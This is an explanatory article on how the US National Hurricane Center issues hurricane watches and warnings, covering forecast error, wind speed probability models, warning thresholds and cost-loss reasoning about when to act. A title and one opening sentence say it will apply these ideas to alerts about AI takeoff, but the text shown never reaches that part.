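# Hurricane watches and warnings: trading lead time against certainty, and what this implies for alerts about AI takeoff

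## What a hurricane watch and a hurricane warning mean

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the federal office in Miami that forecasts hurricanes, issues two main alerts when one threatens the United States coast. A hurricane watch means that hurricane conditions are possible in a named area, generally within about two days. A hurricane warning means that NHC expects them somewhere in that area, generally within a day and a half. Forecasts improve as a storm comes closer, so waiting makes an alert more reliable but leaves people less time to act. The same tradeoff applies to alerts about AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply, mainly because AI systems do the work of improving AI.

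A hurricane is the strongest kind of tropical cyclone, a rotating storm that forms over warm ocean water and draws energy from it. Forecasters classify these storms by maximum sustained wind, the highest one-minute average at ten metres above the ground. A storm is a tropical depression if that wind is 38 mph or less, a tropical storm if it is 39 to 73 mph, and a hurricane if it is 74 mph or more. Meteorologists work in knots, and the two thresholds that matter most for alerts are 34 knots (39 mph, tropical-storm force) and 64 knots (74 mph, hurricane force).

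### What NHC forecasts, and how often

For each storm, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the track (the path of its centre), the intensity (peak wind speed) and the size of the wind field (how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots will extend from the centre in each of four quadrants). The forecasts run to 120 hours, except that those for the extent of hurricane-force (64-knot) winds stop at 72, according to *NHC Tropical Cyclone Text Product Descriptions*. NHC issues a new set every six hours, at 5 a.m., 11 a.m., 5 p.m. and 11 p.m. on the Atlantic coast in summer. Each set comes with a public advisory that lists all watches and warnings, a discussion of the forecaster's reasoning and confidence, and a table of wind speed probabilities for individual towns. Once a coastal watch or warning is in effect, NHC updates the public advisory every three hours. It can also issue a special advisory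 at any time.

The National Hurricane Center releases each forecast three hours after the nominal initial time from which the forecast hours are counted (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). The 11 a.m. advisory therefore starts from the storm's position at 8 a.m., and its "48-hour" forecast is for 45 hours after the release. The 8 a.m. run of the main US global weather model finishes about an hour after the 11 a.m. release, so forecasters take the previous run and shift it to fit the storm's current position.

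After each season NHC measures how far off it was. Track error is the distance between the forecast position of the centre and the position that analysts settle on afterwards. These are the Atlantic averages that Cangialosi and colleagues report, rounded:

| Hours ahead | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track error, 2025 (nautical miles) | 20 | 33 | 43 | 53 | 85 | 111 | 162 |
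| Track error, 2020–2024 (nautical miles) | 23 | 34 | 46 | 59 | 90 | 129 | 185 |
| Intensity error, 2025 (knots) | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Intensity error, 2020–2024 (knots) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |

Part of this growth comes from errors in a storm's forecast speed, which add up over time. If forecasters expect a storm to move at 10 knots and it moves at 11, it will be 24 nautical miles ahead of the forecast after one day and 48 after two. The rest comes from the atmosphere, which is chaotic, so small errors in estimates of today's conditions become large errors in next week's forecast. One- to three-day track errors have fallen by about 75 percent in twenty years, but progress has slowed, and PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* raises the possibility that forecasts are close to the limit set by chaos. Better observation still helps. From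 2021 to 2025, NHC's track forecasts were more accurate at every range when US watches or warnings were in effect, and Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to the extra data that aircraft collect in and around threatening storms. Stronger storms are also easier to track, which may account for some of the difference.

The columns for 48 and 36 hours matter most, because those are the nominal lead times of a watch and a warning. Waiting the twelve hours between them reduced the average track error by about ten nautical miles in 2025 and by thirteen in the five years before, though forecasts for a few storms were far worse than average.

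### The definitions

The current wording is in the National Hurricane Center's *Glossary of NHC Terms* and, for the extreme wind warning, in the National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Names and Definitions* (2025).

| Alert | Condition | How likely | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical storm watch | Sustained winds of 39–73 mph | Possible within the area | Within 48 hours |
| Tropical storm warning | Sustained winds of 39–73 mph | Expected somewhere within the area | Within 36 hours |
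| Hurricane watch | Sustained winds of 74 mph or more | Possible within the area | 48 hours before the anticipated onset of tropical-storm-force winds |
| Hurricane warning | Sustained winds of 74 mph or more | Expected somewhere within the area | 36 hours before the anticipated onset of tropical-storm-force winds |
| Storm surge watch | Life-threatening flooding by water moving inland from the shoreline | A possibility somewhere within the area | Generally within 48 hours |
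| Storm surge warning | Life-threatening flooding by water moving inland from the shoreline | A danger somewhere within the area | Generally within 36 hours |
| Extreme wind warning | Sustained winds of 115 mph or more from a hurricane of Category 3 or above | Occurring or expected | Within one hour |

NHC has used the 48- and 36-hour intervals since 2010. Neither "possible" nor "expected" is defined by a percentage, although forecasters consult computed wind speed probabilities when they decide where an alert begins and ends.

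A hurricane warning for a hundred miles of coast means that the National Hurricane Center (NHC) expects hurricane-force winds somewhere along it, and most of the towns inside may never feel them. A town can also be under a tropical storm warning and a hurricane watch at the same time, because NHC expects tropical-storm-force winds there and thinks hurricane-force winds are possible. NHC marks such areas on its maps with diagonal pink and blue lines, which it describes in its update for the 2026 season.

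Storm surge, the rise in sea level above the normal tide that a storm pushes ashore, has its own alerts because dangerous surge and dangerous wind can occur in different places or at different times. NHC can issue these alerts earlier than the table suggests if strong winds will arrive first and shorten the time for evacuation. It can also include places that should stay dry but would be cut off by flooding nearby. Surge alerts have covered the main Hawaiian Islands only since 2026. A hurricane warning can stay in effect after winds drop below 74 mph if the water is still dangerous. Since 2017, NHC has been able to issue all of these alerts for storms that have not yet formed.

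### Why the clock runs to the first strong winds

NHC measures lead time to the arrival of 39 mph winds, because preparation then becomes difficult and jobs like boarding up windows from a ladder become dangerous. The guide *Evacuation Decision Assistance Tool for Government Officials* also sets this as the deadline for evacuation, because weather and roads become unsafe. News coverage tends to count down to landfall instead, when the storm's centre crosses the coast.

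Tropical-storm-force winds can arrive long before landfall. Suppose that a storm moves at 10 knots and that these winds reach 120 nautical miles ahead of its centre. They arrive twelve hours before landfall, so a household that plans by landfall has half a day less to prepare than it expects. The strongest winds also lie some distance from the centre, so they can hit a coast even if the storm never makes landfall. UCAR's training page *Implement Preparation* recommends that officials who have just decided on an evacuation pay less attention to the eye and more to the edge of the 40 mph winds.

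### One town, one week

The storm just described is heading for Port Ansel, an imaginary town on Florida's Gulf coast. If the forecast holds, tropical-storm-force winds will reach the town at 11 a.m. on a Friday.

At 8 a.m. on the Saturday before, there is no storm. NHC's Tropical Weather Outlook, issued every six hours, gives a patch of disturbed weather far to the south a 30 percent chance of becoming a tropical cyclone within seven days. That counts as low; 40 to 60 percent is medium and 70 or more is high. The figure is the chance that a storm forms, not that it reaches Port Ansel. Residents need to do little more than find out which evacuation zone they live in. Florida's zones generally run from A, the most vulnerable and the first to leave, to F (WUSF, 2022).

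By Monday at 5 p.m. the storm has formed and NHC publishes its first full forecast. The forecast track passes close to Port Ansel late on Friday. But the average track error at four days is well over 100 nautical miles, so people in towns far up and down the coast also have reason to worry.

On Wednesday at 11 a.m., 48 hours before the winds arrive, NHC issues a hurricane watch and a storm surge watch. Advisories now come every three hours. The National Ocean Service's *What is the difference between a hurricane watch and a warning?* tells residents to prepare their homes and review their evacuation plans during a watch. The county's emergency managers are already working out when an evacuation would have to start.

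The hurricane warning follows at 11 p.m., with 36 hours left. The warning means it is time to finish preparing, and to leave if local officials order it. The county orders evacuation at 7 a.m. on Thursday for zone A and all mobile homes. It fully activates its emergency operations centre and checks staffing before opening the shelters. UCAR advises against closing schools yet, because parents can board up windows while their children are in class.

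At 11 a.m. on Friday the wind reaches 39 mph and outdoor work stops. The storm has grown into a Category 3 hurricane. At about 8:30 p.m. the local forecast office issues an extreme wind warning because the eyewall, the ring of cloud around the storm's calm eye, is an hour away with winds above 115 mph. The National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks* advises people to shelter at once in the interior of a well-built structure. This alert is the most certain of the week, but it comes too late for anyone to leave town. The centre comes ashore at 11 p.m.

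### Who warns and who orders people to leave

NHC issues the watches and warnings, and local offices of the National Weather Service add statements on likely effects in their counties. Evacuation orders come from state or local officials. NHC has no power to issue one, and it did not order anyone out of Port Ansel. In Florida the decision usually falls to local emergency managers. In South Carolina only the governor can make an evacuation mandatory, as The Conversation reported at the time of Hurricane Florence in 2018, while North Carolina's governor has the authority but has usually left the decision to local leaders. Local officials also decide in Rhode Island, normally after conference calls with the state and the National Weather Service, according to the State of Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made*.

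These officials work from the clearance time, which is the time from the decision to evacuate until the last car reaches safety. They subtract it from the arrival time of tropical-storm-force winds to find when the evacuation must begin, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2024) sets out. Federal agencies do the studies behind clearance times outside hurricane season, as Craig Fugate, a former head of FEMA, explained in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The science that goes into emergency evacuation orders* (2023). A free program called HURREVAC combines NHC's forecasts with the clearance times from those studies, as FEMA's *HURREVAC* (2024) describes.

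If Port Ansel needs 18 hours to clear, it can start no later than 5 p.m. on Thursday. The county started ten hours earlier so that most people could drive in daylight, which is one of the factors on Rhode Island's list. A city that needs 40 hours would have to start four hours before a warning issued on schedule. Its officials must act on the watch, while NHC is still calling a hurricane "possible", or accept that some people will be on the road when the wind arrives.

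### Lead time, false alarm and miss

Lead time is the time between an alert and the arrival of the conditions that end safe preparation. The 48 and 36 hours in the definitions are targets, and the actual lead time depends on the storm. When Port Ansel's watch was issued, the edge of the tropical-storm-force winds was 480 nautical miles away. If the storm had then sped up from 10 knots to 12, the winds would have arrived after 40 hours, at 3 a.m. on Friday. The county's order at 7 a.m. on Thursday would have left 20 hours for an 18-hour evacuation, while an order at the calculated deadline of 5 p.m. would have left only 10 hours.

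Alerts can also go wrong about place. For any one town there are four outcomes:

| | Dangerous conditions arrive | They do not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert in force** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

The term "false alarm" is slightly unfair. A watch means only that a hurricane is possible, so it isn't wrong if no hurricane comes. If a hurricane comes ashore forty miles along the coast from a town that boarded up, the warning can be correct for its area and still count as a false alarm for the town. The table counts false alarms by what happened in the town, since the town bears the burden of preparing unnecessarily.

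Forecasters turn the four boxes into scores. Cangialosi and colleagues use these scores to judge forecasts of rapid intensification, a rise in a storm's peak winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, and the same scores work for warnings. The probability of detection is hits divided by all events. The false alarm ratio is false alarms divided by all alerts. The critical success index is hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. It leaves out the fourth box, where there was no alert and no event, because nearly every town on the coast falls there on most days and counting them would give any forecaster a high score.

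In an invented example, NHC warns 20 towns, and hurricane-force winds strike five of them and one town outside the warned area. The probability of detection is five in six, the false alarm ratio is 75 percent, and the critical success index is 5/21, or about 0.24. If NHC had instead warned 30 towns, including the sixth one struck, it would have missed none, but false alarms would have risen from 15 to 24 and the index would have dropped to 0.20. The larger warning scores worse, even though it covers every town struck, because the index counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Most people in the sixth town would consider the miss worse.

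## How forecasters decide where to issue a warning

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) deliberately warns more of the coast than it expects a hurricane to hit. A track forecast made a day and a half ahead is usually wrong by tens of miles, and nobody can tell whether the storm will pass to the left or right of the forecast path, so a warning for that path alone would often leave out people who were about to be hit. In *From Uncertainty to Warnings*, a talk to the National Hurricane Conference, Berg (2026) calls watches and warnings "risk communication tools, not explicit forecasts". Risk here means probability times consequence times vulnerability, so a small chance of hurricane-force winds can justify a warning if those winds would do great harm.

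### Adding a margin for error

Forecasters issue a hurricane warning for the places hurricane-force winds could reach, although they time it by when the first tropical-storm-force winds are expected to arrive. They start with the swath, the strip that hurricane-force winds will cover if the storm follows the forecast, and widen it on each side by the typical track error. Berg puts that error at 35 to 40 nautical miles (about 40 to 46 miles) for a 36-hour forecast. The averages for all Atlantic storms are a little higher.

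Suppose the swath of hurricane-force winds is forecast to be 60 nautical miles wide and to meet the coast at a right angle. With 40 miles added on each side, the warning covers 140 miles. If the storm arrives exactly as forecast, hurricane-force winds hit the middle 60 miles and miss the other 80. If it comes ashore 40 miles to the left, they hit the leftmost 60 miles and again miss 80. In both cases, more than half of the warned coast avoids hurricane-force winds, as long as the swath keeps its forecast width.

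The forecast of the storm's size can also be wrong, typically by 5 to 10 miles for the reach of hurricane-force winds, but this adds little to the margin. If errors in track and size are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a 40-mile track error and a 10-mile size error give √(40² + 10²), or about 41 miles. The reach of tropical-storm-force winds is harder to forecast, with errors of about 20 miles, which raises the combined error to about 45 miles. NHC covers the coast on either side of a hurricane warning with tropical storm warnings.

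Towns within the 140 miles face different chances. These are listed below for this example, assuming that track errors average 40 miles and follow a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction.

| Distance along the coast from the forecast track (nautical miles) | Chance of hurricane-force winds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 30 (edge of the forecast swath) | 47% |
| 50 | 26% |
| 70 (edge of the warned area) | 10% |
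| 100 | 1% |

Even a town directly on the forecast track has about one chance in three of escaping hurricane-force winds. On the same assumptions, about one storm in five strays more than 40 miles to the side of the track and brings those winds to some coast outside the warning. To reduce that to one storm in twenty, NHC would have to widen the margin from 40 to 63 miles on each side, and so warn 186 miles of coast when only 60 are hit.

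### Storms that run along the coast

When a storm heads straight for land, a sideways error in the forecast track changes which town is damaged. If the storm is moving parallel to the shore, the same error can determine whether the damage reaches land at all, so the whole warned area may be hit or none of it. Berg adds that a parallel track can also put more coast under a warning.

Suppose a storm's centre is forecast to pass 50 miles offshore, and its hurricane-force winds reach 30 miles from the centre. On the forecast track, those winds stay 20 miles out at sea. With the errors assumed above, there is still about a one-in-four chance that the storm will pass at least 20 miles closer and bring them to the coast. NHC might have to warn 200 miles of shore because of that risk, and about three times in four, nobody there would experience hurricane-force winds.

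In September 2010, NHC issued a hurricane warning for an area that included Cape Hatteras, North Carolina, as Hurricane Earl approached. *Wind Speed and Intensity Probabilities* (Brennan, 2012) describes the forecasts for the cape. At one stage the 36-hour forecast put Earl's centre about 50 nautical miles to its east. The probability of hurricane-force winds at the cape peaked at 36 percent, then fell almost to zero within a day as Earl turned north and then slightly east. The highest sustained wind on the state's barrier islands was 60 knots, four short of hurricane force, although several gusts were stronger. The warning was reasonable because an ordinary track error could have brought the hurricane-force winds ashore.

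### A thousand alternative storms

Widening the swath deals with errors in the track, but a storm can also weaken, grow or speed up. Since 2006 NHC has used a computer model that combines these uncertainties and gives the probability of winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots at each place over the next five days. It replaced a simpler program from 1983, which calculated only the chance that a storm's centre would pass close by. DeMaria, Knaff and colleagues (2009), in *A New Method for Estimating Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities*, describe how the model generates 1,000 alternative versions of the storm:

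1. It takes the official forecast of the storm's position and strength at 12-hour intervals.
2. It shifts each position by an error based on NHC's forecasts of the previous five years. One part of the error puts the storm ahead of the forecast or behind it, and the other puts it to the left or the right.
3. It changes the storm's strength in a similar way and corrects for land. If an alternative storm goes inland where the official forecast stays over water, its winds weaken at the rate observed in past storms.
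4. It gives the storm a wind field. A statistical formula sets the size from the storm's strength, latitude and forward speed, adjusts it to fit the storm's present size, and adds a random variation.
5. It follows all 1,000 storms in short time steps and counts how many bring each wind speed to each place.

The last step is division. In an example from *Wind Speed Probability Products* (Brown, 2018), 370 of the 1,000 storms bring tropical-storm-force winds to Nantucket, Massachusetts, so the probability there is 37 percent.

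The second step needs some care, because a storm that is ahead of its forecast after one day is usually further ahead after two. If the model drew a fresh error every 12 hours, the alternative storms would jump back and forth across the forecast track. It therefore calculates each error from the one before:

error now = *a* × (error 12 hours earlier) + *b* + random part

DeMaria and colleagues estimated *a* and *b* separately for each forecast time. For the step from 36 to 48 hours, *a* is about 1.2 and *b* is small, so an alternative storm that is 30 miles too far right at 36 hours will be about 36 miles too far right at 48 hours, plus or minus the random part. The earlier error explains about 89 percent of the variation in the later one.

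A thousand simulated storms are enough for most purposes. DeMaria and colleagues tested this on Hurricane Ike (2008) by comparing the result with a run of 500,000 storms. The probabilities of hurricane-force winds were off by half a percentage point on average and by 3.8 points at worst. This sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of storms, so cutting the worst case to one point would take about 16,000 storms. Forecast centres don't have nearly enough computing power to run a full physical weather model that many times, as UCAR's *Guide to the Probabilistic Wind Hazard Plots* explains, so the wind probability model uses past forecast errors instead.

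Some storms are harder to forecast than the average of the past five years suggests. Since 2010 the model has allowed for this by measuring how far apart the main track models' forecasts are. The further apart they are, the larger the past errors the model draws from, and the more widely the probabilities spread around the forecast track.

In 2006 and 2007, winds that the model gave a 10 percent chance arrived about 10 percent of the time, and higher probabilities matched outcomes about as closely. For forecasts more than 12 hours ahead, the probabilities were also more accurate than a yes-or-no prediction taken from the official forecast.

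Wind speed probabilities can differ a lot from the impression a forecast track gives. Hurricane Charley was forecast to hit Tampa in 2004 but came ashore near Port Charlotte, well to the south. According to the National Hurricane Center's *About Windspeed Probabilities*, when forecasters ran the probability model for Charley, both places had about a 30 percent chance of hurricane-force winds, as did much of the coast between them. People in Port Charlotte who had looked only at the forecast track would have wrongly felt much safer than people in Tampa.

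Uncertainty about a storm's strength can keep the probability of hurricane-force winds low even when the track is fairly clear. Before Hurricane Katrina crossed Florida in August 2005, the 36-hour forecast was for a hurricane with 80 mph winds, but Brennan puts the chance of hurricane-force winds at any one point on the southeast Florida coast at only 10 percent. The area of those winds was small, and Katrina might not have become a hurricane by then.

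The model also shows when winds could arrive, which matters for deciding when to issue an alert. As Katrina approached the Gulf coast a few days later, one official forecast predicted that tropical-storm-force winds would reach Gulfport, Mississippi, at 6 a.m. on Monday. They arrived at least five hours earlier. The model had given about a one-in-three chance of winds that early.

### How likely a hit is when NHC issues an alert

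Brennan reports that NHC's hurricane warnings from 2000 to 2008 covered an average of 403 miles of US coast per storm, and hurricane-force winds reached 99 of those miles. A place under a warning therefore had about a 25 percent chance of getting hurricane-force winds. Watches covered an average of 477 miles, and hurricane-force winds reached 89 of them, or 19 percent.

In the worked example, the average chance across the 140 warned miles is about 41 percent. Real warnings did worse because forecast errors were larger in those years, some storms weakened or stayed offshore, and the totals include every stretch that NHC warned at any time during a storm.

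A count made afterwards doesn't show what forecasters knew when they issued the alert. In 2008 Mainelli, Knabb and colleagues, in *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities and Their Relationships with Coastal Watches*, looked up the model's probabilities at that moment. They used all fifteen tropical cyclones from 2004 to 2006 for which NHC issued a hurricane watch or warning for the mainland US coast. These are the average chances of hurricane-force winds within five days:

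| Place | When NHC first issued a watch | When NHC first issued a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of the area | 10% | 11% |
| All points in the area | 14% | 17% |
| Points that later had hurricane-force winds | 23% | 32% |

NHC set the edge of the warning area where the chance of hurricane-force winds was about one in ten. Places that later had those winds had an average chance of only about one in three when NHC issued the warning, and that average did not exceed 45 percent in any storm. Most towns under a warning were more likely to avoid hurricane-force winds than to have them.

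The chance also differed less between the watches and the warnings than their definitions suggest. It was almost the same at the ends, and only three percentage points higher for the warnings across the whole area. The timing differed more. NHC issued the watches an average of 50 hours before the centre came ashore, and the warnings 32 hours before.

Fifteen storms are a small sample, and the figures varied widely between storms because a large, strong hurricane gives higher probabilities along the coast than a small, weak one. The study also predates the current lead times. A watch then nominally meant 36 hours' notice and a warning 24, although forecasters were already issuing both earlier. The 10 percent figure is best read as a description of what forecasters did in those years, as NHC had not set it as a rule.

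The critical success index, which counts misses and false alarms as equally bad, was highest when DeMaria and colleagues used a threshold of about 35 percent for hurricane-force winds in the Atlantic within 24 hours. In practice, NHC's forecasters issued warnings at a much lower probability. The two figures cover different periods and aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the forecasters treated a miss as several times worse than a false alarm. DeMaria and colleagues expected a lower threshold for decisions, such as evacuation, where failing to act is very harmful.

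### Hurricane Neki

Hurricane Neki shows how the probabilities and the alerts changed together in a single storm. In October 2009 it moved towards a chain of small, low-lying islands northwest of the main Hawaiian Islands. The Central Pacific Hurricane Center in Honolulu, which then did NHC's job for that part of the ocean, had just moved to the 48- and 36-hour lead times, a year before NHC. Houston, Knabb and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Impact of Increased Lead Time for Tropical Cyclone Watches/Warnings*, give the chance of hurricane-force winds within five days at French Frigate Shoals, an atoll in the chain:

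| Hours after the first watch | Chance of hurricane-force winds | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | Hurricane watch |
| 6 | 11% | Watch extended to more islands three hours later |
| 12 | 22% | Hurricane warning |
| 18 | 33% | Warning continues |
| 24 | 30% | Warning continues |
| 30 | 8% | Warning continues |
| 36 | 28% | Warning continues |
| 42 | 26% | Warning continues |
| 48 | 22% | Warning continues |
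| 54 | 0% | Reduced to a tropical storm warning |

A Coast Guard aircraft evacuated the ten people on Tern Island, part of the atoll, about an hour and a half after the warning. The weather was already getting worse, and Houston and colleagues call the landing and take-off precarious. Three hours later, a ship picked up seven more people from Laysan Island, further along the chain. Both evacuations finished shortly before tropical-storm-force winds arrived, and the warning had given less than the intended 36 hours' notice.

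Neki then weakened and passed French Frigate Shoals as a tropical storm. In the four-box table, the hurricane warning counts as a false alarm for the atoll. But the people on Tern Island could leave only by aircraft. If the forecasters had waited until a hurricane was more likely than not, they would never have issued the warning, because the probability peaked at 33 percent. Even waiting for that peak would have taken another six hours, and by then the aircraft might not have been able to land.

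### One threshold to issue, a lower one to cancel

After finding the 10 percent pattern, Mainelli and colleagues turned it into a rule that could give forecasters a first draft of an alert. The alert would include every point on the coast with at least a 10 percent chance of hurricane-force winds within 48 hours for a warning, or within 72 hours for a watch. A point would stay in the alert until its chance fell below 1 percent. The alert would also have to cover a reasonable length of coast when first issued.

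The large gap between the 10 percent threshold for issuing an alert and the 1 percent threshold for lifting it reflected NHC's existing practice of lifting alerts at much lower probabilities than those at which it issued them. The gap is useful because probabilities fluctuate between forecasts, and with a single threshold, alerts would be repeatedly issued and lifted.

At French Frigate Shoals, the chance fell from 30 percent to 8 percent, then returned to 28 percent six hours later. With a single threshold of 10 percent, the forecasters would have cancelled the hurricane warning and reissued it at the next full forecast. With a cancellation threshold of 1 percent, the warning would have stayed in force until the chance dropped to zero, which is when the forecasters reduced the warning. The issuing threshold matches their decisions less well, because they issued the first watch at 8 percent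 and the rule would have delayed it by at least six hours.

The rule soon became more elaborate. Schumacher, DeMaria and colleagues reran the model for the Atlantic storms of 2004 to 2008 and found a strong statistical link between its probabilities and the places NHC had warned (*Objective tropical cyclone warning guidance using Monte Carlo wind speed probabilities*, 2010). In 2009, US military forecasters in the western Pacific tried thresholds based on those warnings and liked them.

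Rules of this kind imitate past forecasters, including any habit of warning too much coast or too little. After NHC's forecasters raised concerns at a training session in June 2011, DeMaria and Kidder changed the method in *Advanced Applications of the Monte Carlo Wind Probability Model* (2011). They chose a hit rate (the share of hits the rule should catch) and a lead time, and worked out the thresholds from those instead of trying to reproduce old warnings. Setting either target too high produced an impractical number of false alarms. With NHC's own hit rate and the standard lead times, the rule gave slightly fewer false alarms than NHC had. But they tested it on the same five years of storms that supplied the hit rate, so this was not an independent check.

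*Probabilistic Guidance for Tropical Cyclone Inland Wind Watches and Warnings* (Camposano, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, the Wind Hazard Recommender. The Recommender has a separate probability threshold for issuing each type of wind alert and a lower one for ending it, with further limits on sudden changes. NHC tested it in 2021 and 2022, and in the 2023 season forecasters used it routinely in the eastern Pacific and experimentally in the Atlantic. Before then, they usually started from the single official forecast and judged for themselves how much margin to add.

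The Recommender matters most inland. NHC sets coastal alerts together with local offices of the National Weather Service, but the local offices issue the inland ones, and neighbouring offices can disagree. If they all start from the Recommender's draft, a county is less likely to be under a warning while the one next to it has no alert. The thresholds for these recommendations tend to be low, which Berg justifies by the severity of the possible harm.

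### What forecasters still decide for themselves

Forecasters treat a recommendation as a starting point and can change it. They first consider continuity with the alerts already in force, and also where the next forecast is likely to go. If a forecaster expects the track to shift west over the coming day, it may make sense to include towns on that side now to give them extra hours to prepare, even though the present numbers don't yet require it.

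Forecasters may also distrust the model's numbers, because the model assumes that today's errors will resemble past ones. Berg says this assumption may be wrong for unusually difficult forecasts and for potential tropical cyclones, which are disturbances that threaten land before they have become storms.

The decision also depends on how vulnerable a place is. Two places with the same 10 percent chance may need different treatment if one is a town with good roads and the other is an atoll that people can leave only by air or sea. A hurricane that misses one town on a long coast usually hits another nearby, but one that misses a small island may hit nothing. Neki also led to a hurricane watch for Johnston Island but never directly affected it. Houston and colleagues wanted more work on thresholds for small islands, since the 10 percent figure came from long stretches of mainland coast.

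Finally, forecasters consider the time of day, the day of the week and holidays. In training exercises in 2009, the Honolulu forecasters worked through past hurricanes, including Iniki, which struck Kauai in 1992, and decided at each step whether to issue an alert. They could consider that a warning at 11 p.m. might reach fewer people than one earlier in the evening.

Port Ansel's warning came out at exactly that hour. A forecaster could have issued it at 5 p.m. instead, with 42 hours left. Residents would have heard about it over dinner, and the county would have had the evening to prepare its evacuation order. But the forecast would have been made six hours earlier, with a slightly larger error, so the warning would have had to cover a few more miles of coast.

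## When it pays to act before being sure

At the edge of a warned area, the chance of hurricane-force winds has typically been about one in ten when NHC issued the warning. Whether people there should act on so small a chance depends on how much acting costs and how much loss it prevents. A decision rule called the cost-loss model compares the two. The rule suits a now-or-never choice, but hurricane forecasts improve every six hours, so officials also have to decide whether to wait for the next one.

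### The cost-loss rule

Call the cost of acting C, the loss that acting prevents L, and the probability of a hit p. Someone who acts pays C whether or not the hurricane comes. Someone who does nothing loses L if it hits and nothing if it misses, so their average loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

C < p × L, which is the same as p > C/L

L covers only what acting would save. If the surge will destroy a house whether or not its owners leave, L for an evacuation includes the owners' lives but not the house.

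Suppose food, water and batteries cost 1 unit and prevent a loss of 50 if a hurricane hits. Stocking up is then worthwhile if the probability of a hit is above 1/50, or 2 percent. If evacuating costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worthwhile only above 10 percent. At 5 percent, a household should stock up, spending 1 to avoid an average loss of 2.5, but should not evacuate yet, since it would spend 10 to avoid an average loss of 5. A two-level alert system fits this pattern, with cheap steps at the first level and expensive ones at the second.

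The rule also explains why evacuating can be worthwhile even if most evacuations are false alarms. If a town evacuates 100 times when the risk is 15 percent, it spends 1,000 units. A hurricane hits about 15 times, and the evacuations prevent a loss of about 1,500 units. The town is about 500 units better off, although about 85 evacuations were unnecessary. At a risk of 10 percent, it would break even with about 90 false alarms.

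### Waiting for a better forecast

Suppose again that the risk is 15 percent. This time the town knows that in 12 hours a new forecast will put the risk at either 50 percent (with a chance of 0.3) or zero (with a chance of 0.7). Under the simple rule it should leave now, because 15 percent is above the 10 percent threshold. But the threat will probably be gone by tomorrow.

Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs nothing if the threat disappears. If it doesn't, the town evacuates late, which again costs 10, and there is a 50 percent chance that the hurricane hits a town that is less well protected than it could have been. If *s* is the share of the protection that the delay gives up, this adds 0.5 × 100 × *s*, or 50*s*. The average cost of waiting is therefore

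0.3 × (10 + 50*s*) = 3 + 15*s*

| Share of protection lost by waiting (*s*) | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 20% | 6 | 10 |
| 40% | 9 | 10 |
| 47% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 12 | 10 |

Waiting is better as long as the delay gives up less than about 47 percent of the protection.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let *q* be the chance that the town will still have to evacuate after the next forecast. On average, waiting saves (1 − *q*) × C, the cost of evacuations that the next forecast makes unnecessary, and gives up *s* × p × L in protection. Waiting is better when the saving is larger than the lost protection, which in the example means when *s* is less than 7/15, or about 0.47.

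This result depends heavily on how much uncertainty the next forecast will remove, and waiting is worthwhile only if that forecast could change the decision. If the risk were going to become 25 percent or zero, instead of 50 percent or zero, the town would still have a 60 percent chance of having to evacuate, and waiting would be better only if *s* were below 27 percent. If the new figure were going to be 12 or 18 percent, waiting would have no benefit, because both are above the 10 percent threshold.

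It also depends on *s*, which can't be obtained from a weather forecast. Port Ansel needs 18 hours to clear, so delaying its order from 36 to 24 hours before the first strong winds loses no protection. If it delays from 24 to 12 hours and people leave at a steady rate, a third of them won't get out in time, so *s* is about a third and waiting costs 8, which is still less than 10. But people caught in their cars may be in more danger than at home. If their losses are twice as high, *s* doubles to two-thirds and waiting costs 13.

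The example also assumes that a late evacuation costs no more than an early one, and that only averages matter. If *s* is 40 percent, waiting is one unit cheaper on average but has a 15 percent chance of losing 40 units that an early evacuation would have saved. Many communities would pay the extra unit to avoid that risk.

A large part of the difference between a watch and a warning is whether there is still time to wait. NHC has issued watches at nearly the same probabilities as warnings, so a threshold based on probability alone would often have given the same advice for both. But after a watch, a town with a short clearance time can wait for another forecast or two and still get everyone out.

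### Regnier and Harr's simulated storms

In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Eva Regnier, who studies decision-making, and Patrick Harr, a meteorologist, proposed replacing the choice between "protect" and "don't protect" with a choice between "protect" and "wait". Their rule is to prepare if C is less than p × L minus the value of waiting. In the example with *s* at 20 percent, doing nothing would cost 15 on average and waiting would cost 6, so the value of waiting is 9. The town should wait, because C is 10, which is more than 15 − 9 = 6.

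Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, then tested the idea on simulated storms threatening Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. According to Lederer (2008), in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*, they divided the Atlantic into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. From the tracks of 538 storms between 1950 and 2002, they counted how often a storm in one cell moved to each of the others within six hours. For part of the Caribbean and the nearby Atlantic, they also recorded the storm's direction, because a turn there strongly affects where it will come ashore. They counted a storm as a hit if its centre passed through the target's cell or one of six cells around it.

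Preparing in time costs 10 percent of L, the loss that preparation prevents. After the deadline the cost rises, reaching L when the storm arrives. The calculation starts with a storm that has arrived at an unprepared target, where the cost is L, and works backwards. For a storm one step away, the model compares the cost of preparing now with the average cost across all the places the storm could be six hours later, and takes the smaller. Repeating this for positions further out gives the best choice for a storm in any cell.

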